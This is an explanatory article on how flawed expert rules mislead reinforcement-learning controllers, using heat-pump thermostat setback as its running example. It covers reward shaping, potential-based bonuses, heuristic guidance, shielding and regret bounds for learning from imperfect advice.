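# Imperfect Expert Rules in Learned Controllers: How They Mislead and How to Test Them

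## Expert rules and learned controllers

A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and chooses what to do next, such as a thermostat or a robot's steering software. Some controllers learn their behaviour by trial and error. To speed this up, engineers often add expert rules, which are rules of thumb from people who know the system. Some of these rules are wrong, or right only in some situations, and a controller that relies on one can end up performing worse than one that learned without help.

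Home heating is a simple example. The US Department of Energy tells householders that turning the thermostat down by 7–10°F (about 4–6°C) for eight hours a day can save as much as 10% a year on heating and cooling. This works because a cooler house loses heat more slowly. But the department also warns that this "setback" can cancel the savings in a house with a heat pump. A heat pump draws heat from outside, which takes fairly little electricity, and most heat pumps have an electric heating element as a backup. The element can be four times less efficient than the pump, according to *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy* (Ruelens, Iacovella and colleagues, 2015). When the thermostat setting goes back up in the morning, the house needs a lot of heat at once, and the element comes on.

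Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024), in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, recorded this in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. On a mild day with a plain schedule of 20°C overnight and 22°C from the morning, the element switched on at six o'clock and heating used 44 kWh. On a much colder day, a predictive controller also let the house cool overnight but warmed it up gradually, and heating used about a quarter less energy.

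The opposite rule, to hold a heat pump at a constant temperature, isn't right either. In simulations by Ruelens and colleagues, a learned thermostat used 4–9% less energy than a constant setting over 100 winter days. It let the house cool during working hours and began reheating early enough to keep the element off. A well-insulated house could wait about two hours longer to start reheating than a leaky one. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, tells heat-pump owners to work out what the warm-up will cost before they adopt setback.

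### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it to score higher. Every quarter of an hour, the thermostat that Ruelens and colleagues built reads the *state*, which consists of the day, the time, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the sunshine. It picks an *action*, which is one of ten power levels for the heat pump. It then receives a *reward*, which is minus the electricity used, with a huge penalty also subtracted if the house is outside the comfortable range. The controller's *policy* is its mapping from states to actions.

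What the learner tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) per step:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The *Q-value* of an action is the return to expect after taking that action now and following a given policy π from then on. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

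Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the state that follows, V^π(s′) the return expected from there under π, and E an average over chance. A learner that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one in each state.

An expert rule is in effect a claim that one action has a higher Q-value than the alternatives in a given kind of situation. Such claims are hard to judge by eye. With setback, for example, the saving starts immediately, but the cost comes hours later, when the element turns on.

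Estimating Q-values from scratch takes a great deal of experience. Cheng and colleagues note that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, needed more than 10⁸ samples. A thermostat that makes a decision every 15 minutes would take about 2,850 years to collect 10⁸ samples. Small problems need far fewer (the simulated thermostat had a mature policy after about 30 days, because it stored and reused every observation), but the number of samples grows with at least the square of the number of steps the learner must look ahead. Learning is even harder when rewards are rare. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, used a grid game in which the learner must fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room, with no reward until the end. An unaided learner scored near zero throughout training.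 In July 2026, *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* still called this kind of learning "notoriously sample inefficient".

The learner has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this can be unsafe or use up costly resources in a real plant. A correct rule is therefore useful even if it spares the learner only part of this search.

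### Five ways to give a learner a rule

The same wrong rule can be a passing nuisance or a permanent handicap, depending on how the engineer puts it in.

One way is to add reward. An engineer who believes in setback could give the thermostat a small bonus for every hour the house spends below 18°C. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) explains that this can help when the true reward is rare or late, because a bonus at every step gives the learner something to follow. But the learner now maximises a different sum. If the rule is wrong, more training only makes the learner better at the wrong task, and the true reward can't correct this while the bonus outweighs it. The engineer has to withdraw the bonus over time or give it a "potential-based" form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

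Cheng and colleagues withdraw the guidance, and they show why with a learner in a row of ten cells. A small reward lies close by on the left, while a larger return lies to the right, beyond a penalty. They gave the learner a guess of each cell's value, taken from a short-sighted policy that goes for the nearby reward. The learner didn't find the best policy while that guess carried half the weight, but it is guaranteed to find it as the weight falls to zero. A policy that performs poorly can still provide good guidance. Guesses from a policy that moves at random worked much better, although that policy earns even less from the starting cell. Its values rose and fell in the same direction as the true ones.

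A gentler way is to suggest actions and leave the learner free to ignore them. Kadkol and Wong do this during exploration. At the start of training, their learner follows the advice a quarter of the time, acts at random another quarter, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. A fifth of the way through, the advice share has dropped to 2.5%. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), the adviser instead rates situations as good or bad, and the program shifts the probabilities of the actions that lead to them. Bad advice wastes trials, but every trial still yields a true reward, and those rewards eventually outweigh the advice. Toro Icarte and colleagues use advice only to choose which untried action to explore next. Their learner continues until it has tried everything it can reach, so it arrives at an optimal or near-optimal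 policy whatever the advice was. But even sensible advice can delay this. In one of their grid worlds, learners advised to get the key found a decent policy quickly, but took longer than an unadvised learner to find the best one.

Often the expert knowledge already exists as a working controller, such as a hand-tuned feedback loop, that the learner can consult at any moment. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compare several ways to use such a controller. The learner can estimate the Q-values of the expert's action and its own, and take the action with the higher value. It can also let the expert run the first part of each episode and take over earlier as training proceeds. Both methods let the learner stop relying on a bad expert, provided its own estimates become good enough. In a third method, the learner only adds a bounded correction to the expert's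 action. This is very safe when the expert is nearly right, but when the expert is far off, the correction reaches its limit and the learner cannot move further from the expert's action, even if doing so would earn more reward.

A hard constraint goes further by removing actions. An action mask is a function that marks which actions are allowed in each state. A shield, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, is a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the system. People mostly use masks to exclude impossible actions, but *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) also uses them to impose human rules of thumb. A wrong rule does the most harm as a hard constraint. If the best policy needs a forbidden action, the learner never tries it or sees its reward, and so gets no evidence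 against the rule. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that an incorrect constraint can eliminate the optimal policy, whereas advice is only a recommendation.

Even when a safety constraint is correct, the best policy under it may earn less reward than an unconstrained one, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes. That loss is acceptable if the danger is real. But a shield needs some model of which actions are unsafe and when, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) acknowledged, and errors in that model become errors in the shield. Shielding can also leave a learner less safe once the shield is removed. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learners that trained behind a shield without feedback on the actions it blocked never learned the constraint themselves, and with the shield off they broke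 the safety rules more often than learners that had never had one.

A bonus and a ban differ in degree. *VAM* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, treats a forbidden move as one that carries a penalty. A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty, but as the penalty grows without limit, the preference against the move becomes a prohibition.

Finally, an engineer can build the rule into the policy before learning starts. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations* (2026) trains the policy network to maximise the probability of the expert's recorded actions, and pretrains the network that estimates values on the same records, before trial and error begins. A learner that starts this way also copies the expert's mistakes. Kadkol and Wong found that their learner's performance collapsed temporarily while it unlearned the wrong actions.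 They avoided this by giving the learner initial estimates of how promising each situation was, but no initial preference among actions. With either start, learning from reward can correct the expert's mistakes because the initial weights can change, but it can't correct mistakes built into the policy's fixed structure. Berthelot and colleagues observe that a learner that can only adjust an existing controller's settings can never produce behaviour that those settings don't allow.

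### How a rule can be wrong

Some rules are too general. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in the video game *Kangaroo*, the seemingly harmless rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" spoiled the learning of a program that had done well without it. Such a rule needs another condition to limit when it applies.

Other rules were right for a different plant (the system under control). Setback, for example, suits a gas furnace but can fail on a heat pump. Berthelot and colleagues consider this mismatch normal in industry, where engineers typically tune a controller on a nominal model that differs from the system they deploy it on.

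A rule may also leave out a variable that matters. A schedule that starts reheating at the same hour in every house ignores insulation. Kadkol and Wong wrote a deliberately bad set of rules for their grid game, based only on the square directly ahead and not on what the agent was carrying, so the agent might try the door before it had fetched the key. This fault can be hard to repair because nobody may be measuring the missing variable. Ruelens and colleagues, for example, had no sensor for the heat stored in a building's walls and used the last ten indoor temperatures and heating actions as a substitute.

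Whether a rule is right can depend on whose goal the controller serves. *Optimal Coordination of Heat Pump Demand Flexibility and Battery Energy Storage* (2026) modelled a neighbourhood of heat pumps on one power line. Never preheating with the electric element cut heating energy by 21.3%, compared with 16.3% when preheating was allowed, but it also led to a higher peak load on the line, 8.0 MVA compared with 7.7. A householder would want the rule and the grid operator wouldn't, and data about houses can't settle which of them the controller should serve.

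The last kind is the hardest to spot because each rule seems reasonable on its own, so an engineer who tests rules one at a time could approve them all. The thermostat in the study by Ruelens and colleagues had a comfort rule. If the room fell below 18.5°C, the backup element ran until the room reached 20.5°C, regardless of the learner's commands. That rule is reasonable, and so is letting an empty house cool down. But with both in place, a controller that started reheating too late triggered the backup element and used more energy than one that had never turned the heating down.

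### Why competent experts hold wrong rules

Even capable experts can supply wrong rules. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when expert intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails and Klein much of his showing how well it works, but they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a chance to learn them through long practice and good feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal intensive care nurses have both, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, however clever they are.

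An expert can become more certain of a wrong rule every year if using it changes the outcomes he later counts as evidence. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

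By this standard, home heating is only a moderately good setting for learning from experience. The physics is regular enough, but the bill comes weeks later and depends on the weather and who was at home as well as on the thermostat. Even Pergantis and colleagues, with sensors all over the house, had to adjust for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature before they could compare energy use across days. Somebody who has recommended thermostat setback for thirty years may never have had a clear chance to find out where it fails.

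Expertise is also uneven. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable can be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think such unevenness is the norm. Engineers face this problem whenever they ask a specialist about a neighboring field, which *Complex Model Transformations* describes as a typical source of uncertain advice. Experts can't use their confidence to tell where their skill ends, because a hunch from real skill and a hunch from a crude shortcut feel the same to them.

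In another of their examples, neonatal nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't say how. When researchers identified the cues the nurses used, a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A true expert may therefore give a false rule because it poorly describes what she does.

### The case against using rules at all

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers rely far too much on human knowledge. He reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know about the problem, which helps in the short term and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, and a method with less human knowledge and much more computation overtakes theirs. He argues that built-in knowledge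 complicates a system in ways that make it worse at using the extra computation, and that adding it takes time away from work on general methods.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity is still needed and has only moved, for instance into designing special chips for particular networks. His view has some merit. AlphaStar used a great deal of computation, but it still learned its first policy from human games.

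The more important limit on Sutton's argument is that it relies on examples such as Go, where a program can play itself millions of times and losing does no harm. More computation can give a heat pump's controller more simulated winters to learn from, but not more real ones, and the simulated winters are only as good as the simulator. Pergantis and colleagues put the error of even the best building models at 15% or more, about as large as the hoped-for savings. Across published field trials on whole buildings, they found average reported savings of 15% when the new controller was compared with measurements of the old one, and 26% when it was compared with a simulation of the old one. Where trials are expensive or dangerous and the simulator is unreliable, a roughly correct rule may be the best information available.

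Sutton's warning about the plateau still holds, especially for rules that the learner can't drop (the ban, the fixed form and the permanent bonus). It applies much less to advice that fades. His complaint about researchers' time is also weaker now that people don't have to write the rules themselves. Kadkol and Wong had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write theirs. The easiest task needed no corrections and the hardest needed about six rounds, and some of the rules sent the agent in circles. An engineer can now get a page of plausible rules in minutes, but knows less about where they came from than if a colleague had supplied them.

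## What can be proved about learning from wrong advice

Researchers have proved that a learner given completely wrong advice can still reach the best policy, provided the advice enters in one of several forms. Most of the proofs give no upper bound on how long the learner takes to recover, which can matter as much as the final policy in a real plant.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

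In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016) reports in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the program rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point.

A smaller example has the same fault. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the only road to a goal worth 5 runs through a waypoint, two steps before the goal. An expert recommends the waypoint, and an engineer pays the learner a bonus of 1 each time it enters. Counting from its first entry, a learner that carries on to the goal earns

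1 + 0.9² × 5 = 1 + 4.05 = 5.05

A learner that keeps stepping off the waypoint and back on, so that it enters every second step, earns

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

So the learner circles forever, even though the expert was right about the road. A bonus of 0.9 would have been harmless, because circling would then earn 4.74, less than the 4.95 for reaching the goal. But to calculate the largest harmless bonus, an engineer must know the goal's value and distance, which are usually what the learner is there to find out.

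Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a guess of how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 1 at the waypoint and 0 everywhere else, entering the waypoint earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Leaving it earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes one step later. Each circuit therefore earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and going on to the goal earns 4.05, just as they would without a bonus.

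The same cancellation happens on every route and with every potential. Over T steps the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum "telescopes" to its two ends. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to nothing and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That is the potential of the state where the learner started, which no later choice can affect. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In terms of Q-values,

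Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ includes the bonus. The bonus takes the same number off every action in a state, so the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that this equation holds for any policy, which means that a policy that comes close to the best return with the bonus also comes close to it without.

The argument holds even if Φ is wrong. Suppose the engineer gives a dead end a potential of 1. The learner receives a bonus of 0.9 for entering, then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for every step it stays. The discounted sum of these penalties is −1 from the first step after entry, or −0.9 from the moment of entry, which cancels the bonus.

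The proof needs some conditions, which Bahrpeyma (2026) sets out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the task goes on forever, the potentials must stay within fixed limits. If it ends, the final potential must not depend on what the learner did, which designers usually ensure by setting it to zero in every final state. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If an engineer leaves a potential of 10 on a worthless exit, the learner receives a reward of 9 for taking it, which is more than the goal is worth, and the episode ends before the learner loses any of that reward.

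Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of bonus on transitions is safe unless the engineer knows more about the task. Giving a bonus only once stops the learner from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which route the learner prefers. For example, a single bonus at a waypoint on the longer of two roads could make the learner choose that road. A bonus at every step can also encourage the learner to prolong the episode. The rewards in that study came from a language model and didn't have the potential-based form, so they weren't guaranteed to be safe.

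### How long a wrong potential delays learning

The theorem covers which policy is best and sets no limit on how long a learner takes to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, because it can steer exploration away from the states that matter. The paper proposes using a language model to supply the shaping, but its pilot ran with shaping switched off to save computing time, so it is still unknown whether the model's advice speeds up learning or slows it down.

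*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a learner that keeps its Q-values in a table, receiving a bonus based on a potential Φ is equivalent to starting with Φ(s) added to all the Q-values for each state s. Suppose one learner receives the bonus and another starts with the added values instead. After a step from s to s′, the added values change the second learner's update by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is exactly the bonus. Given the same experience, the two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities under all the common methods of choosing. A potential therefore acts as a set of starting guesses, and a wrong potential delays learning by however long the learner takes to unlearn them.

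How much wrong initial values slow learning depends on whether they are too high or too low. When the task is to reach a goal, Wiewiora notes, a learner that starts with values that are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. If the values start too high and the environment has no randomness, the time is only polynomial. When the learner tries an action whose value is too high, the result is worse than predicted, so it lowers the value and moves on to other actions, but it may never try an action whose value is too low.

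For the same reason, adding a constant to every potential can affect learning, although it expresses no new preference. Adding c changes each bonus by −(1 − γ)c, so with γ = 0.9, lowering all the potentials by 10 raises every bonus by 1 (except on a step that ends the episode). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives constant shifts that make the same advice more effective. The right shift depends on the learner's starting Q-values and the task's rewards.

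Wiewiora's equivalence is exact for tables, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks. Results with networks have been modest. When Cheng and colleagues added a potential-based bonus to a standard deep-learning algorithm for controlling simulated robots, the algorithm did worse than with the original reward. They think one reason is that the bonus changes the scale of the values, to which such algorithms are very sensitive. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how strongly the engineers weighted them. Bahrpeyma's review finds established answers about when shaping preserves the best policy, but only limited results, for particular constructions, about when it makes a task easier to learn.

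An engineer who notices that a potential is misleading can change it during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this leaves the best policy unchanged, provided each bonus uses the potential in force when the learner left one state and the potential in force when it arrived at the next. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training. Many modern learners store old transitions and learn from them again later. If a program updates the arrival potential of a stored transition but not its departure potential, Devlin and Kudenko's proof no longer applies.

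### Turning any advice into a potential

Many expert rules don't assign a value to states at all. "Push the cart the way the pole is leaning" recommends an action, and an expert would find it hard to turn this into a number for every position of cart and pole. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that would accept any advice the expert could express as a score. Let E(s, a) be that score, for example 1 for every recommended action and 0 for the rest. Alongside its Q-values, the learner builds up a second table, Φ(s, a), by treating −E as a reward. Once this table has settled, it satisfies, on average,

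Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action taken in s′. Rearranged, this becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = E(s, a). The potential-based bonus is now the expert's own score, and it seemed that any advice at all could have the protection of Ng and colleagues' theorem.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) showed that it could not. Because the new potential depends on the action, the bonus takes a different amount off each action's Q-value, and the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. According to the 2015 paper, the amount to add back was the potential's initial value, so a table that started at zero needed no correction. But a telescoping sum that begins at time t leaves behind the potential at time t, so the initial value is correct only for the first decision. In the waypoint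 example, a learner using the uncorrected method would end up with a plain bonus of 1 for every entry and would go back to circling.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four squares, with an expert who rewarded every move away from the goal. The learner never settled on the shortest route, even when they raised its initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 50%. The 2015 experiments had used only good advice, so nobody had noticed the problem. Adding the current potential back let the learner find the shortest route.

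The corrected method also made good advice harmful. When the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. The table of potentials becomes more negative as training goes on, so the learner later subtracts more for an advised action than the bonus it received for that action earlier, and the advice ends up discouraging the action it favours.

Behboudian and colleagues then gave up on changing the reward. In their *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, the learner estimates Q from the true reward alone, keeps the table of advice separate, and picks the action with the highest value of

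Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign is there because Φ adds up negative scores. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the advice has no influence and the usual guarantees for an unadvised learner apply. In the four-square grid, this learner found the shortest route despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised learner on a 20 × 20 grid and on the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

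The weakness of the method is the choice of C. Behboudian and colleagues set it to 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, since bad advice should be phased out quickly and good advice kept longer. An engineer with an untested rule doesn't know whether it is good or bad. The guarantee holds for any C, so it doesn't help in choosing one, and a long schedule can waste many trials on a wrong rule.

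In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) instead have the learner use past returns to choose between the expert's advice and its own Q-values at the start of each episode. Standard methods for this choice assume that each option has a fixed average return, but the learner's own return starts low and rises with practice. A mediocre expert therefore has higher returns at first, and the learner may follow it for many episodes when it should be practising. In their simplest method, the learner picks each option half the time until the expert's average return falls below its own, and then drops the expert permanently. The learner can still reach the best policy because it never drops its own. But its average includes all its poor early episodes, so it can keep using an expert for some time after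 overtaking it. Satsangi and Behboudian also acknowledge that an unlucky run could eliminate a good expert.

Their faster methods need two assumptions, which they call strong. Each option's expected return must never fall as the learner uses that option more, and must not depend on how often the learner has used the other option. The second assumption is doubtful if the learner also learns from episodes in which it follows the expert, and such learning is much of the reason for having an expert.

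### Replacing the distant future with a guess

A potential-based bonus leaves the learner with a task as long as the original. Even if Φ were exactly the best return obtainable from each state, so that looking one step ahead would be enough, an ordinary algorithm wouldn't know that and would go on exploring long sequences of actions. The heuristic-guided reinforcement learning of Cheng and colleagues, which the example of the ten cells introduced, shortens the task itself. It takes a guess h(s) of the best return from each state and changes both the reward and the discount factor:

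new reward = r + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)]

new discount factor = λγ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while λ = 0 makes the learner look only one step ahead and rely on h for everything after that. For values in between, h replaces the part of the future that the lower discount factor cuts off. If γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the discount factor is 0.45, and the learner looks about 1.8 steps ahead instead of 10, measured as 1/(1 − discount factor). A shorter task needs far fewer samples, and λ rises during training to restore the original task.

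The drawback of this saving is that the added reward no longer cancels. Suppose a learner is one step from a goal worth 5 and one step from a worthless dead end where it could stay forever, and h values the dead end at 12. If h were used as a potential, this error would do no lasting harm, because the learner would lose in the dead end whatever it had gained by entering. With λ = 0.5, the new reward instead adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 12 = 5.4 on every step in the dead end and subtracts nothing. The learner expects 5.4/(1 − 0.45) = 9.8 from the dead end, so it ignores the goal. It switches to the goal only when λ passes about 0.92.

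Cheng and colleagues prove that the shortfall of any policy π from the best possible return splits exactly into two parts:

V*(start) − V^π(start) = regret + bias

The regret comes from π not being the best policy for the altered task, and more practice can reduce it. The bias comes from the altered task differing from the real one, so even a learner that solved the altered task perfectly would still have it. Lowering λ makes the regret easier to reduce with a limited number of samples, but increases the bias that a bad h can cause. Adding the same constant to h in every state changes neither the regret nor the bias, so only the differences in h between states need to be right.

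If h is within ε of the true best values everywhere, apart from such a constant, the bias is at most ((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² × ε. For γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5 this is about 30ε. A bound that depends on the single worst error in any state isn't much use in a large task, so Cheng and colleagues also derive a finer one:

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ × (underestimation + overestimation)

The underestimation term adds up how far h falls below the true best value in the states the best policy visits, with discount factor λγ. The overestimation term adds up how far h exceeds the best value obtainable in the altered task, in the states the learner's own policy visits, with the full discount factor γ. With the same numbers as before, an error of 1 in every visited state adds 1.8 to the underestimation term but 10 to the overestimation term.

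The two terms also cover different states. Underestimates in h affect the bound only at states the best policy visits, while overestimates affect it at any state the learner visits, and a high h attracts the learner. If the guess for the dead end had been 12 too low, for example, the learner would have correctly avoided it. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that each overestimate does more harm than each underestimate, but it is a good reason to prefer cautious guesses.

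Cheng and colleagues give a precise test for whether h is cautious. They call h *improvable* if in every state some action makes r + γE[h(s′)] at least h(s), so looking one step ahead with the best action never lowers the estimate. The overestimation term then can't be positive. The true returns of any policy pass this test, even if the policy is poor, so an engineer could estimate h from an old controller's records.

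A cautious guess can still mislead, though. The misleading guess in the row of ten cells was improvable because its values were a policy's true returns. That policy never crossed the penalty, so the guess was too low along the route to the larger reward.

In tests on simulated robots, with 30 runs for each setting, heuristic guidance generally sped up learning. The gain was small on a running "half-cheetah", and on a swimmer the learner may have settled on a worse final policy. Cheng and colleagues tuned the schedule for λ separately for each robot and each heuristic, which an engineer with one real plant can't easily do. On a hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ at about 0.95 almost throughout. The proof that a bad h does no permanent harm requires λ to reach 1, so it hardly covers this schedule.

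### Regret when part of the advice is wrong

The guarantees for shaping concern the policy a learner ends up with. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, instead measure the total reward lost during training, compared with following the best policy from the first step. They call this the regret, using the word more broadly than Cheng and colleagues do. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, it is *sublinear*, and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

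Their learner works with a table of S states and A actions, in episodes of H steps. Without advice, the regret of the best algorithms grows roughly as √(SAT), leaving out the factors that depend on H and some logarithms. Golowich and Moitra give the learner a prediction of the best policy's Q-value for every action in every state, without telling it which predictions are wrong. Under a condition on these predictions, they prove that regret grows only as

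√(|F| × T)

where |F| is the size of what they call the fooling set. This set contains the cases in which a prediction is higher than the best return truly obtainable from that state, or makes an inferior action look exactly as good as the best one. If 100 out of 10,000 cases are in the fooling set, the bound is a tenth of what it would be without advice. A bad action with far too low a prediction isn't in the set, because the error gives the learner no reason to try it.

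The condition is that the predictions must not underestimate the best action in any state. (A version of the theorem tolerates small underestimates, but adds a loss proportional to T.) Golowich and Moitra use an example to show why the condition is needed. In a task with a single state, the best of A actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 1 − Δ. If the prediction is 1 − Δ for every action, it is wrong only for the best one, but the learner can't tell which that is. It has to try them all and loses about A/Δ, the same as without advice. If the one wrong prediction is for an inferior action instead, the loss is only about 1/Δ.

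An engineer can't check this condition without already knowing the best policy, so the algorithm also has to survive when it fails. In the single-state version, the learner spends a fraction λ of its steps exploring without the predictions (this λ has nothing to do with the one in heuristic guidance). This gives it a chance to discover that the best action is better than predicted. Afterwards it uses the predictions, but moves any that conflict with its observations back into the range that the data allow. With many states, errors can build up from step to step, so each state has its own exploration phase. Leaving out H again, the bounds are

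any predictions: √(SAT/λ)

predictions that meet the condition: √(λSAT) + √(|F| × T)

Both bounds are sublinear, so the learner always recovers from bad advice, although it may lose more along the way than it would have without advice. At λ = 0.01, for example, the exploration part of the bound for good advice is ten times smaller than at λ = 1, but the bound for arbitrary advice is ten times larger. Another version of the algorithm lets the user state the largest regret they would accept and sets the balance from that.

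Whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm depends on whether experience can correct them. In Golowich and Moitra's theorem, an underestimate of the best action can wipe out the whole benefit of the advice, while each overestimate does only limited harm. Their learner tries an overrated action, sees the true reward, and lowers its estimate, just as Wiewiora's learner does when its starting values are too high. In heuristic guidance, overestimates do the most harm because h is part of the reward itself, and poor results don't change it until λ rises. An engineer should therefore lean towards high guesses if the learner can revise them and towards low ones if it can't, at least where trying an overrated action isn't dangerous.

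These results can't predict how much harm a wrong rule would do in a real building. The theorem covers only tasks whose states and actions can be listed in a table, and Golowich and Moitra did not try to keep the factors in H small. The bound for arbitrary predictions has H¹⁰ under the square root. A thermostat that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, and 96¹⁰ is about 7 × 10¹⁹. Since regret can't exceed T when each reward is at most 1, the bound would be trivial until the thermostat had made more than that many decisions.

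### Predicted models, forecasts and paid advice

Some newer theorems cover other kinds of advice. *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices* (2025) studies a learner that is given a single prediction of how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The prediction is fixed in advance and may be wrong. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) An engineer's approximate model of a plant is this kind of advice.

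*Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts, such as wind speed over the next few hours. Suppose a battery operator must either store energy or sell it, and each choice is right half the time and earns 1 when it is right. No policy can average more than 0.5 without a forecast, but an operator who follows a forecast that is right 80% of the time averages 0.8. An imperfect forecast can therefore lift a controller above the best policy that lacks it, which is the standard Golowich and Moitra use to measure regret. An expert rule can't produce this gain because it gives the same advice whenever the same situation recurs. Lu and colleagues calculate the value of forecasts that contain errors or cover only some of the actions, and they test their method on wind energy storage.

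*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) considers an adviser that charges for each answer. The learner estimates how much an answer would improve its next decision, knowing that the estimate is off by at most β. It asks only if the estimate minus β covers the price c, so every answer it asks for is worth the price. When it doesn't ask, the estimate is below c + β, so the true gain is below c + 2β and the learner misses less than 2β after subtracting the price. But this guarantee compares the learner with an ideal that judges each question separately, and the paper stresses that even this ideal can do arbitrarily badly over a whole training run, because an early question might change everything the learner does later or use up a call that would have been more valuable later.

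The paper proves that asking for advice has an overall benefit when situations recur. If the learner's own choice loses at least g each time, the adviser supplies an action that loses at most ε with probability η, and the learner can reuse this action m times, then one question saves at least ηm(g − ε) − c on average, where c is the loss from asking. With g = 0.5, ε = 0.1, η = 0.6 and m = 20, the saving is at least 4.8 − c. The calculation assumes that when the adviser fails, the learner returns to its own choice and loses only c more than if it hadn't asked. To do this, the learner needs a signal that the advice has failed, and a plausible wrong rule doesn't provide one.

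## Experiments that give a learner a wrong rule

The proofs show that a learner can recover from wrong advice, but most don't show how quickly. To find out, researchers deliberately give learners flawed advice and compare their results with those of learners given better advice or none.

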